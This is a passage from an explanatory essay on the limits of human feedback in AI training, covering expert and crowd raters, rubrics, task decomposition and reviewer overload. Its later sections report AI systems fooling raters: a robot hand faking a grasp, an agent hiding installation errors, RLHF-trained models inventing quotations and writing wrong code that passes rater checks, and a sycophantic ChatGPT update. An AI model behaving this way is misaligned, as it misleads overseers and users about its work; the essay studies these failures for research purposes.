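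That is weaker evidence for hiring experts than it may sound, because the experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all the pairs. In a second collection of judgements, the researchers who had built the test and experts they had recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the unanimous pairs. So two groups of experts differed from each other about as much as experts differed from the crowd. Much of the disagreement may come from differences of taste between any two groups and have little to do with expertise.

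Both groups also ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns against relying much on this, because changing the group moved each model's win rate by about two percentage points, enough to reorder a longer list of closely matched models. He also suspects, but did not test, that a reward model would reflect the disagreements, since it learns from individual judgements rather than the final ranking.

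Non-experts do well when they have a clear rule to apply. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), attentive non-experts used written coding rules to sort texts into categories. Three studies found no evidence that they disagreed with the original experts more than with each other. The experts had trouble with the same texts as the non-experts, and agreement between experts dropped from 93% to 60% on the texts where language models disagreed most. More expertise would not have settled these cases, because the text or the rule was ambiguous.

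Medical answers are a harder test of non-expert raters. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably and barely distinguished between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. With Google's Gemini, however, they put more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. Fifteen raters are too few to settle much, but a reward model can't learn which answers are better from a rater who likes them all about equally.

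Some faults in medical answers are very hard to notice without training. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians checked whether chatbots had left out critical information. In one example, an answer tells a heavy drinker how to quit without mentioning that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. Another gives advice on a child's fever but omits that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Both answers could be clear, kind, and accurate in every sentence. A layperson who looked up each statement could still miss the omission, because noticing it requires knowing what the answer should have included.

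In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared fiction passages by human writers and AI systems. When the AI systems worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI passages for quality. But the general readers hardly agreed with each other about individual passages. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

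So the general readers' judgements were mostly noise with a small shared preference, which a reward model trained on enough of them would learn. Whether that preference is a bias in the sense of the calculation above depends on the developer's goal. It is the right answer by definition if the goal is prose that the public enjoys, but if the goal is prose that literary readers admire, it is wrong, and training on more of these judgements makes the result worse.

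The gap between these groups can also narrow. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which trained writers preferred human prose for quality 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay readers did. After the developers fine-tuned the AI system on a particular author's books, both groups preferred its writing, and the gap shrank to 6.7 points. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that had helped the trained writers recognise AI text. If so, the experts' advantage came partly from spotting faults that a better system no longer has.

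### From crowds to specialists

In 2023, Xue and colleagues described a trend away from expensive expert feedback and towards crowd workers, with ChatGPT as their example. By 2025 and 2026, much research on training and testing language models had moved the other way, towards specialists and the rubrics, or scoring guides, they write. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowds can label simple images but cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound.

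According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), companies still often hire data workers who may lack knowledge of the subject. Specialists can write a rubric once, like an answer key, and leave the marking to cheaper raters or AI systems.

According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which uses such lists to train language models, a good list should capture the facts and reasoning steps that experts consider essential, give more weight to the important ones, and penalise common mistakes. Each item should also make sense by itself, so that someone without knowledge of the subject can apply it. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists in travel planning and academic research wrote items of this kind. Each item had to be a single claim with an explicit condition for passing.

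For the drinker who wants to quit, a physician could write the checklist item "warns that withdrawal can be physically dangerous". Anybody could then check an answer for the warning in a few seconds. The item gives the rater the one piece of medical knowledge they lacked, so they can notice when an answer leaves the warning out.

Raters' accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the rubric. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used a rubric to choose the better of two answers. They were right 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics generated by an AI model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An AI judge's accuracy fell similarly, from 83.0% to 54.0%. A bad rubric can give raters a shared bias, because everyone who follows it makes the same mistake.

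This makes the specialists who write rubrics the scarce resource. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) calls expert-written rubrics the bottleneck in its field. It leaves open whether experts could correct generated rubrics at an acceptable cost, and notes that criteria fixed in advance may be unable to capture some qualities of legal work, such as judgement and persuasiveness.

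*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports the same limit in physics marking. An AI system and human instructors agreed well on items tied to explicit evidence, such as whether a student had recognised a standard relationship between quantities. They agreed less on items that required interpretation or following a long procedure, which people also find hard to mark consistently.

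Even a short, apparently clear rubric item can depend on knowledge that its author forgot to write down. In the study of cultural images, a researcher who had not taken part in the discussions with community members applied the resulting rubrics. This researcher took the wording of one item to forbid all embellishment, which was stricter than its designer had intended. Clearer wording would fix some misreadings like this, but someone who knows what the item was for has to notice them first.

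The limits of rubrics are clearest when the work being judged is a research paper. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists set open research problems, and the resulting AI-generated papers were judged with rubrics written before the scientists had seen any of them. The rubric-based verdict on whether a paper had pursued the direction the scientist asked for matched the scientist's own in all 41 cases. The rubrics also covered about 97% of the major weaknesses that scientists raised as reviewers, and the rubric-based verdicts matched the scientists' judgments on about 80% of those. But the rubrics cover only necessary conditions, and *Into the Unknown* leaves scientific merit to experts. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story, which would be hard to turn into a rubric item that a non-expert could check.

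Specialists who judge work directly also do things that no rubric lists, since a rubric, like a set of software tests, covers only what its author thought of beforehand. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) observed experts questioning AI systems about scholarly papers. The experts designed their own questions to test particular abilities, checked numbers and tables closely, and sometimes reconsidered whether a surprising answer was a valid reading of a badly worded question.

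### Has non-expert judgement run out?

On one reading of this record, non-experts have taught language models all they can. Raters once had to reject incoherent text, but now they compare two fluent answers that differ in their facts, omissions and soundness. The medical ratings and the move to specialists fit this reading. The work of Hosking and colleagues also fits, but it is weaker evidence because their crowd workers were short of time as well as knowledge.

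Another interpretation is that ordinary people remain the right judges of taste and usefulness. This is convincing for taste, because trained writers can say what is wrong with a paragraph but have no special authority over what other people enjoy. Their low agreement with general readers is a reason to decide who the writing is for before hiring anyone to judge it.

Usefulness is more complicated because patients can judge some parts of it and physicians others. A patient knows better than any physician whether an explanation was understandable, and the answers that physicians rated highest were sometimes the ones patients found hardest to follow. A developer who hired only physicians as raters might train a chatbot to give excellent advice that few people can use. But clear advice is useful only if it is also safe, and patients cannot judge its safety by reading it. If a developer asks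 laypeople which answer is more useful, a single preference therefore won't show how much of their choice reflects clarity and how much reflects a guess about safety.

The third premise, that people without expertise judge well enough, therefore holds for qualities that raters can experience directly and for those that a specialist has already turned into checks anyone can apply. For other qualities, more raters won't help, and better instructions help only up to a point. A developer can ask users whether an answer is clear and specialists whether it is sound, but this gives up some of the savings that made non-expert feedback attractive. It also assumes that specialists can judge the work in the time available, which gets harder as the work gets longer.

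## Tasks too large for one person to judge at once

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent on software projects that take a week each, and a specialist needs four hours to read a finished project. Comparing two projects then takes eight hours. The Atari agents of 2017 each learned from 5,500 comparisons, which at this rate would take 44,000 hours, or about 22 years of full-time work.

The developer would also learn very little from each of those eight-hour comparisons. The choice carries at most one bit of information, as it does for two short clips, and training still gives equal credit to every step of the preferred project, including its mistakes.

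A simple model illustrates how much length matters. Suppose agent A gets one particular decision right and agent B gets it wrong, while all their other decisions are equally likely to be good or bad. The rater always prefers the agent with more good decisions and picks at random if they tie. With 25 decisions per clip, about the number of steps in an Atari clip, the rater prefers A 61% of the time. With 1,000 decisions per project, that falls to 52%, and detecting the smaller advantage takes about 40 times as many comparisons. This is only a rough guide, because real decisions differ in importance and a disastrous one would stand out sooner.

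Raters can compare short clips quickly, but the clips don't show consequences that appear later. An agent that skips writing tests on Monday gets more done that day than one that writes them, but its bugs appear on Friday. A rater who sees only an hour of Monday's work would have to foresee those bugs, which takes experience that non-experts don't have.

### Splitting a book into parts

*Decomposition* means dividing a task until a person can judge each part, then using the parts to help judge the whole. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used it to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A person took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and another hour to summarise it. In the time raters needed for 100,000 smaller judgements and example summaries, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 full books.

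The procedure works from the bottom up:

1. A program cuts the book into sections, about 200 for a typical book.
2. The model summarises each section in up to about 100 words. It also sees its summaries of the preceding sections, so that it can follow the story.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The program and the model repeat this, with up to eight summaries at a time, until a single summary covers the book. This usually takes four rounds of summarising in total.

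Like InstructGPT, the model learned first from examples that raters wrote and then from their comparisons of its summaries. The raters started with the opening sections of books and moved up once the model's summaries of them looked reasonable.

Raters could train the model without reading a whole book, because at every level they judged a summary only against the text that the model had summarised. At the lowest level this text was a passage from the book, and at higher levels it was a sequence of the model's earlier summaries. Raters took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to make each comparison.

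Testing the book-summarizing models, however, required people to read whole books. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the others from 1 to 7, which took nearly 1,000 hours of reading. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse.

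### How errors build up between levels

Summaries of full books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level, because mistakes from every level end up in the final summary. If an important fact has a 90% chance of being kept at each level, it has a 66% chance of surviving four levels.

An example from *Pride and Prejudice* shows why raters may not catch these mistakes. In one passage, a character asks for another's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater at the next level sees the proposal in the input and has no reason to doubt it. If a later summary mentioned a dance instead, the rater would have to mark it as inaccurate. The final summary will be wrong even if every rater follows the instructions perfectly.

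Some information disappears even if nobody makes a mistake. In a novel, resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small details, none important enough to include in a summary of its chapter. In a mystery, a detail can look trivial until the last chapter explains it. Raters who judge early sections face the same problem as a rater who sees only Monday's work.

More feedback on the upper levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the first group of sections and their joint summary did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they found that raters agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries, so poor summaries at the lower levels can also make feedback on the upper levels less reliable.

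The researchers would have preferred raters to judge each summary against the original text, using the lower summaries as a guide. That would have let a rater discover the dance, but GPT-3 could read only a few pages at once, and the change would have made the raters' task harder. Decomposition does at least let someone who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary trace it through the levels to the passage it came from.

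### Splitting the decisions before the work begins

A person who asks an AI system for a recipe-sharing website may get thousands of lines of code that they cannot read. They can still say what they want the website to do if asked the right questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks such questions before any coding starts and uses the answers to write a product requirements document, a detailed description of what the software should do.

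The system turns the opening request into a tree of topics, from the product's purpose to its business rules and design. For each topic at the end of a branch, the user picks or ranks options, or replies that they don't care or don't know. The system records the preference and revises the remaining topics to fit.

To test it, Zhou and colleagues had language models write requirements documents for 37 real websites. Each document represented the hidden wishes of a non-expert user, played by another language model that knew these wishes but opened with a vague request. A third model checked what share of the wishes the finished document satisfied. The design follows sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a capable model and experts score the result, except that language models replaced both the non-experts and the experts.

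| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form conversation | Tree of small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline 54% improvement compares the last two columns for Gemini. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because free-form conversation with Gemini did worse than asking no questions. The gains over the coding tools were 39% for GPT-5, 4% for Claude and 19% for Gemini.

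The simulated users also had an unusually complete idea of what they wanted. Someone who wants a recipe website has probably never thought about its business rules, and may choose an option without understanding what it commits them to. Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases with requirements the researchers supplied. The documents matched those requirements better as the person answered more questions, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

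Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. In one version, the only feedback was how often the simulated user replied "don't care", which requires no expertise. The average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the true requirements raised it to 0.559, so the non-expert signal alone provided less than a third of the total gain.

Answering small questions beforehand takes less work than discovering a misunderstanding in a finished website. However, the researchers warn that an early misunderstanding can grow as the system builds on it, much as a misunderstanding of the marriage proposal would in a book summary. The method helps people state their goal, but not judge whether the code achieves it. For example, a user can choose who may see private recipes but still cannot tell whether the finished website keeps them private.

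### Letting specialists rule out answers

Some short questions are still too broad for any one specialist. A patient's symptoms might point to a disease of the heart, the lungs, the nerves or the gut. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong but can often rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from answers that only rule out a possibility.

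Each question has $K$ options, and each option has its own specialist. For every question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is correct. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while the more common "no" rules out one option.

The developer then counts how often the AI system chose an option that a specialist had ruled out. If specialists make no mistakes, this never happens when the system is right. When it is wrong, there is a $1/(K-1)$ chance that the option it chose is the one ruled out. Let $A$ be the system's accuracy and $q$ the share of questions on which it avoided the ruled-out option. Then

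$$1 - q = \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

Suppose specialists rule out one of four options on each of 200 questions, and the system chose the ruled-out option on 20 of them. Then $q = 0.9$, and the developer can estimate the system's accuracy as $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$ without knowing the correct answers. This matches the count of 20, because a system that is 70% accurate gets 60 of the 200 questions wrong, and its choice would be the ruled-out option on a third of those.

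Ruled-out options give a less precise estimate than complete answers. The standard error is 6.4 percentage points with 200 ruled-out options, but would be about 3.2 with 200 complete answers. To match the precision of complete answers, the developer needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many questions. That is 3.9 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many if there are 16 options and the system is right only 20% of the time.

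Yin and colleagues tested the method on several sets of questions. On medical abstracts, ruled-out options gave an average accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from complete answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, ruled-out options gave 10.8%, a figure too uncertain to be useful, and complete answers gave 19.4%. Combining many ruled-out options with a few complete answers gave the steadiest estimates.

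They also used ruled-out options to guide a program that searches for better ways to organise language models into agents. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. This is promising, but the researchers tried two versions of the signal and reported whichever worked better.

No specialist took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from answer keys, so the correct answer was never ruled out. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. In the example with four options, if 2% of the ruled-out options were the correct answer, the estimate would fall from 70% to 66.4%. The method also needs a list of possible answers, each within some specialist's field. This suits a diagnosis, or a software fault that must lie in one of several components. A family's investment plan is much less suitable, because a tax adviser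 and a pensions adviser can each find their own part acceptable when the plan as a whole is wrong for the family.

### When the parts are still hard to judge

Splitting a task helps less if some of the parts still require judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from AI safety research. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. One part of the task is deciding how much an experiment on a different, specially built model shows about the new one. There is no checklist for deciding this, and experts may disagree. Yet most proposals for splitting tasks assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

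The same paper replies that splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leaves open how far this is true for such research.

Splitting a project into parts that are easier to judge is reasonable, but it does not always make the overall verdict more accurate. Suppose a rater judges a whole project correctly 60% of the time, and each of its ten parts correctly 90% of the time. If the verdict on the project is right only when all ten judgements are right, and the errors are independent, its accuracy is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The rater would need to be right about 95% of the time on each part just to get back to 60%. Errors on single parts would matter less in a project where later work exposes earlier mistakes, and asking several raters about each part helps when their errors are random. Another opinion may not help much where experts disagree because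 the question itself is unclear.

Combining the parts can also go wrong, even when every judgement is sound. Suppose four studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four mislead is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. If the only risk is that an assumption shared by all four is false, the chance is 20%. A rater who judges one study at a time cannot notice that the studies share an assumption. Studies by copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing methods do not handle this problem satisfactorily.

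One idea in the paper is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from these studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. People would have far less to read and fewer results to combine. But the new studies could score well and still repeat an error found throughout the original research.

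### When there are too many parts

Software teams have long split their work into parts that one person can judge. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and a colleague reviews it before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this system at a mid-sized software company after AI tools began to write most of the code. The company's chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

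The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
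| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the total number of pull requests grew so much that the number with a human comment still rose by about two thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

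It is harder to say whether the code got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking for problems. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may see different results.

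These reviewers were professional programmers, and the work had been split into pull requests small enough for one of them to judge. But there were more pull requests than the available people could review.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people understand a sample of their work instead of reviewing every change. An independent auditor would pick one contribution, which might consist of hundreds of changes, and ask the team responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they could not, development of that contribution would stop until they could. The proposal is meant for companies that build advanced AI, and it relies on experts being able to understand the work if they take the time. The team would only have to understand the inner workings of AI models as well as the rest of the industry does.

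## When behaviour looks right to the rater and is wrong

One of the robots in the 2017 project was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be gripping it. In an animation OpenAI published, the hand does look at a glance as if it is holding something.

This behaviour could arise without any intention to deceive. Early in training, the hand presumably sometimes drifted in front of the object by chance. Raters chose those clips because they looked like progress, and the reward model learned to score an overlap between hand and object highly. An overlap is much easier to achieve than a grip. Every part of the method worked as intended, since the raters answered honestly, the reward model predicted their answers, and the agent earned a high reward.

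The researchers solved the problem without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth. But they first had to notice that raters were being fooled. In a simulation, anyone who suspects this can check the hand's actual position. There is no such easy check for a treatment plan or a large program.

### Why more comparisons do not help

Majority votes correct random errors but make a shared bias worse, and a reward model has the same weakness. Suppose raters choose a convincing wrong answer over a right one 60% of the time. The reward model fits their choices best when it predicts that same 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that the wrong answer must score higher by

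$$R_{\text{wrong}} - R_{\text{right}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of this difference is about 0.20, so the reward model still has a small chance of ranking the right answer first. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and that chance is practically zero.

A difference of 0.41 may sound harmless, since these raters still pick the right answer four times in ten. But training can greatly enlarge it. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually include a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best under this combined objective multiplies the original odds of the wrong answer against the right one by

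$$e^{(R_{\text{wrong}} - R_{\text{right}})/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

If the original model gave the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer rise to about 58 to 1, or 98% of the time. A weak penalty like this lets the agent improve a lot where the raters are right, but it also makes the agent follow their mild biases almost every time.

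### Mistakes by the reward model and mistakes by the rater

An agent can also earn a high reward for behaviour that raters would reject if they saw it. This happens when the reward model predicts the raters' judgements badly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. Then they optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models.

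The smaller model's score kept rising as they optimised harder, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When they generated $n$ answers and kept the one the smaller model liked best, the gain according to the large model closely followed the formula

$$\text{gain} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The gain is greatest at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage.

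Fresh judgements help when raters dislike what the agent has found, as in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. With the robot hand, another round of comparisons would have produced more votes for placing the hand in front of the camera, because that looked right to the raters.

A developer can find out which problem they have by showing raters the agent's latest behaviour. If the reward model scores it highly and the raters reject it, the reward model is wrong, and the raters' new answers will help correct it. If the raters also approve, the developer still doesn't know whether the behaviour is good. Gao and colleagues could not include mistaken approval in their experiment because they treated the large model's judgement as correct by definition.

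### Raters who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the second case mathematically. It assumes a rater who knows exactly what they want and reasons sensibly, but sees only part of what the agent does. The rater forms a belief about the rest and judges the behaviour by its expected value given that belief.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log of messages. In a version with invented numbers, the installation works 70% of the time, whatever the agent does. A working installation is worth 10 points, a failure that the user knows about is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −5, because the user will waste time on it later. Normally, a successful installation prints nothing and a failed one prints an error. A rater who sees an empty log thinks the installation had an 80% chance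 of working, and so values the result at $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$.

The agent can behave normally, suppress the error messages so that the log is always empty, or print a detailed report of every step. The report removes all doubt, but the user loses 1 point for reading it.

| What the agent does | True average value | Rater's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves normally | 7.0 | 4.9 |
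| Prints a detailed report | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Suppresses errors | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The rater ranks the behaviours in the exact reverse of their true order. Normal behaviour scores badly because its successes look uncertain (7 points instead of 10) and its failures are visible. Training on these judgements would therefore teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation* because the agent earns approval by making the rater overestimate its work.

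If the developer made it impossible to suppress errors, the agent would learn to print detailed reports. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent corrects the rater's underestimate in a way that leaves the user worse off, though it does less harm than hiding failures.

Their main theorem is that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong. Let $J$ be the true average value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the rater's average estimate. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work, counting zero when they don't, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

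$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

For the agent that suppresses errors, this is $5.5 + 3.6 - 2.1 = 7.0$. If training finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ but another policy is truly better, the trained policy has a lower $J$ and a $J_{\text{obs}}$ at least as high, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. This means the rater overestimates the trained policy more, underestimates it less, or both.

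The argument assumes unlimited comparisons and a perfect reward model, so more data cannot remove the problem. Lang and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes infer the true goal if they know what the rater could see and how the rater forms beliefs about the rest. In other cases, two different goals would produce identical judgements, so no amount of feedback can distinguish them.

A real rater might eventually learn that this agent hides errors. They would then value an empty log at its true average of 5.5 points, and hiding errors would no longer be the best strategy. But the normal agent's successes also leave an empty log, so it would be rated even lower than before, and the detailed report would get the highest rating. The rater would no longer be misled, but the agent would learn overjustification instead. To get normal behaviour, the developer would have to let the rater test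 whether the software works.

### An experiment with raters short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with real people, whereas the robot hand is an anecdote and the theorem concerns an idealised rater. Researchers who had studied misleading language models before had usually produced the behaviour on purpose, for example by telling the model to deceive or by training it on deliberately flawed rewards. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether fairly ordinary training would produce it when nobody intended it.

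The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. One was QuALITY, a set of reading questions on passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The raters saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students.

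The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. They tried three rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of question, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Programming had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. Raters then judged the models' work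 on 250 questions from each task, without knowing whether it came from before or after reinforcement learning.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' judgements that were wrong | Wrong work that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

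The models got hardly any better at either task, but raters approved of their work more often. The last column gives the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS (written as percentages in the paper's summary). Both are increases of around 60% over the original rates.

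In the first row, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option question, which is worse than random guessing. They also seem to have rejected correct answers more often. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, a 6.0-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in errors imply that wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points and wrong rejections by 4.8. By the same calculation, almost all the additional errors in programming were wrong approvals.

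Carelessness doesn't explain why the raters made more errors after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the raters in the three conditions, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

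The arguments and programs changed after reinforcement learning. Before it, a model arguing for a wrong answer might defend one option and then switch to the other, or invent evidence that was obviously irrelevant. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. For a question about open-access journals, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

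The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on running tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all of the rater's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the rater noticed only that the original model's program was wrong. Raters also looked for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

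Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness to check whether the original reward was responsible. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong work that raters approved rose much less. On the reading questions, the model trained this way gave generally unconvincing explanations, and raters often marked themselves as unsure. This supports the idea that the earlier models learned to persuade because their rewards were imperfect.

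They also tried to detect wrong programs by probing the model's internal activity. Probing had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it was little better than guessing. Detecting deception that researchers planted is therefore poor evidence that a method will detect deception that training produces by accident.

### What the raters and the reward models could see

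The most obvious limit of this experiment is that raters had only three minutes with a passage of 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. They could search for a quotation or skim a few paragraphs, but they could not check an argument against the whole passage. Wen and colleagues reply that anonymous users who rate chatbots often spend only about a minute. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a model of quick feedback, but with half an hour, the same raters might have been misled much less by the trained model's answers.

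A more serious doubt is whether the first reward model for the reading questions was given the passages. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question, the options and the argument as inputs to this model, but not the passage. The summary also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs. Some published answers quote the passages, so the summary may be incomplete. But the human judgements used for the reward model came from a debate study by Khan and colleagues, in which the judges could not read the passages.

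If the reward model lacked the passage, it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one and could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% would then show the effect of training that rewards only plausibility. This is useful because many real raters cannot check the evidence, but it is less informative about raters who can. The Chatbot Arena reward model is closer to what developers use, though Chatbot Arena's users were judging general conversations, not answers about these passages.

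The programming result avoids this problem, but its reward did not come from human judgements. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, which was meant to imitate the way raters judge programs. The imitation was quite good, since its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between raters and true correctness. Still, this reward does not encourage a model to handle harder cases, and a reward model trained on experienced programmers' judgements might have detected more mistakes.

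The pay scheme may also have made the raters overconfident. On programming tasks, they earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was right, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for answering "unsure". A rater who guessed at random and claimed full confidence would average $5. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they meant to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as real probabilities. Because the same scheme applied before and after training, it probably affects the error rates themselves more than their increase.

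These doubts make the exact percentages hard to apply elsewhere. The general finding seems safer to apply, because it appeared with three different rewards on two tasks and fits what Hosking and colleagues found about assertive answers. The raters were skilled readers and programmers, limited more by time than by expertise, so non-experts judging the same programs would presumably have been easier to mislead.

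Unlike the 2017 method, this training used fixed rewards. Fresh comparisons would probably not have helped, though, because the raters approved of the model's new behaviour more than the old.

### Approval from ordinary users

Chatbot companies can collect judgements far more cheaply from their users, who rate answers for free, than from hired raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

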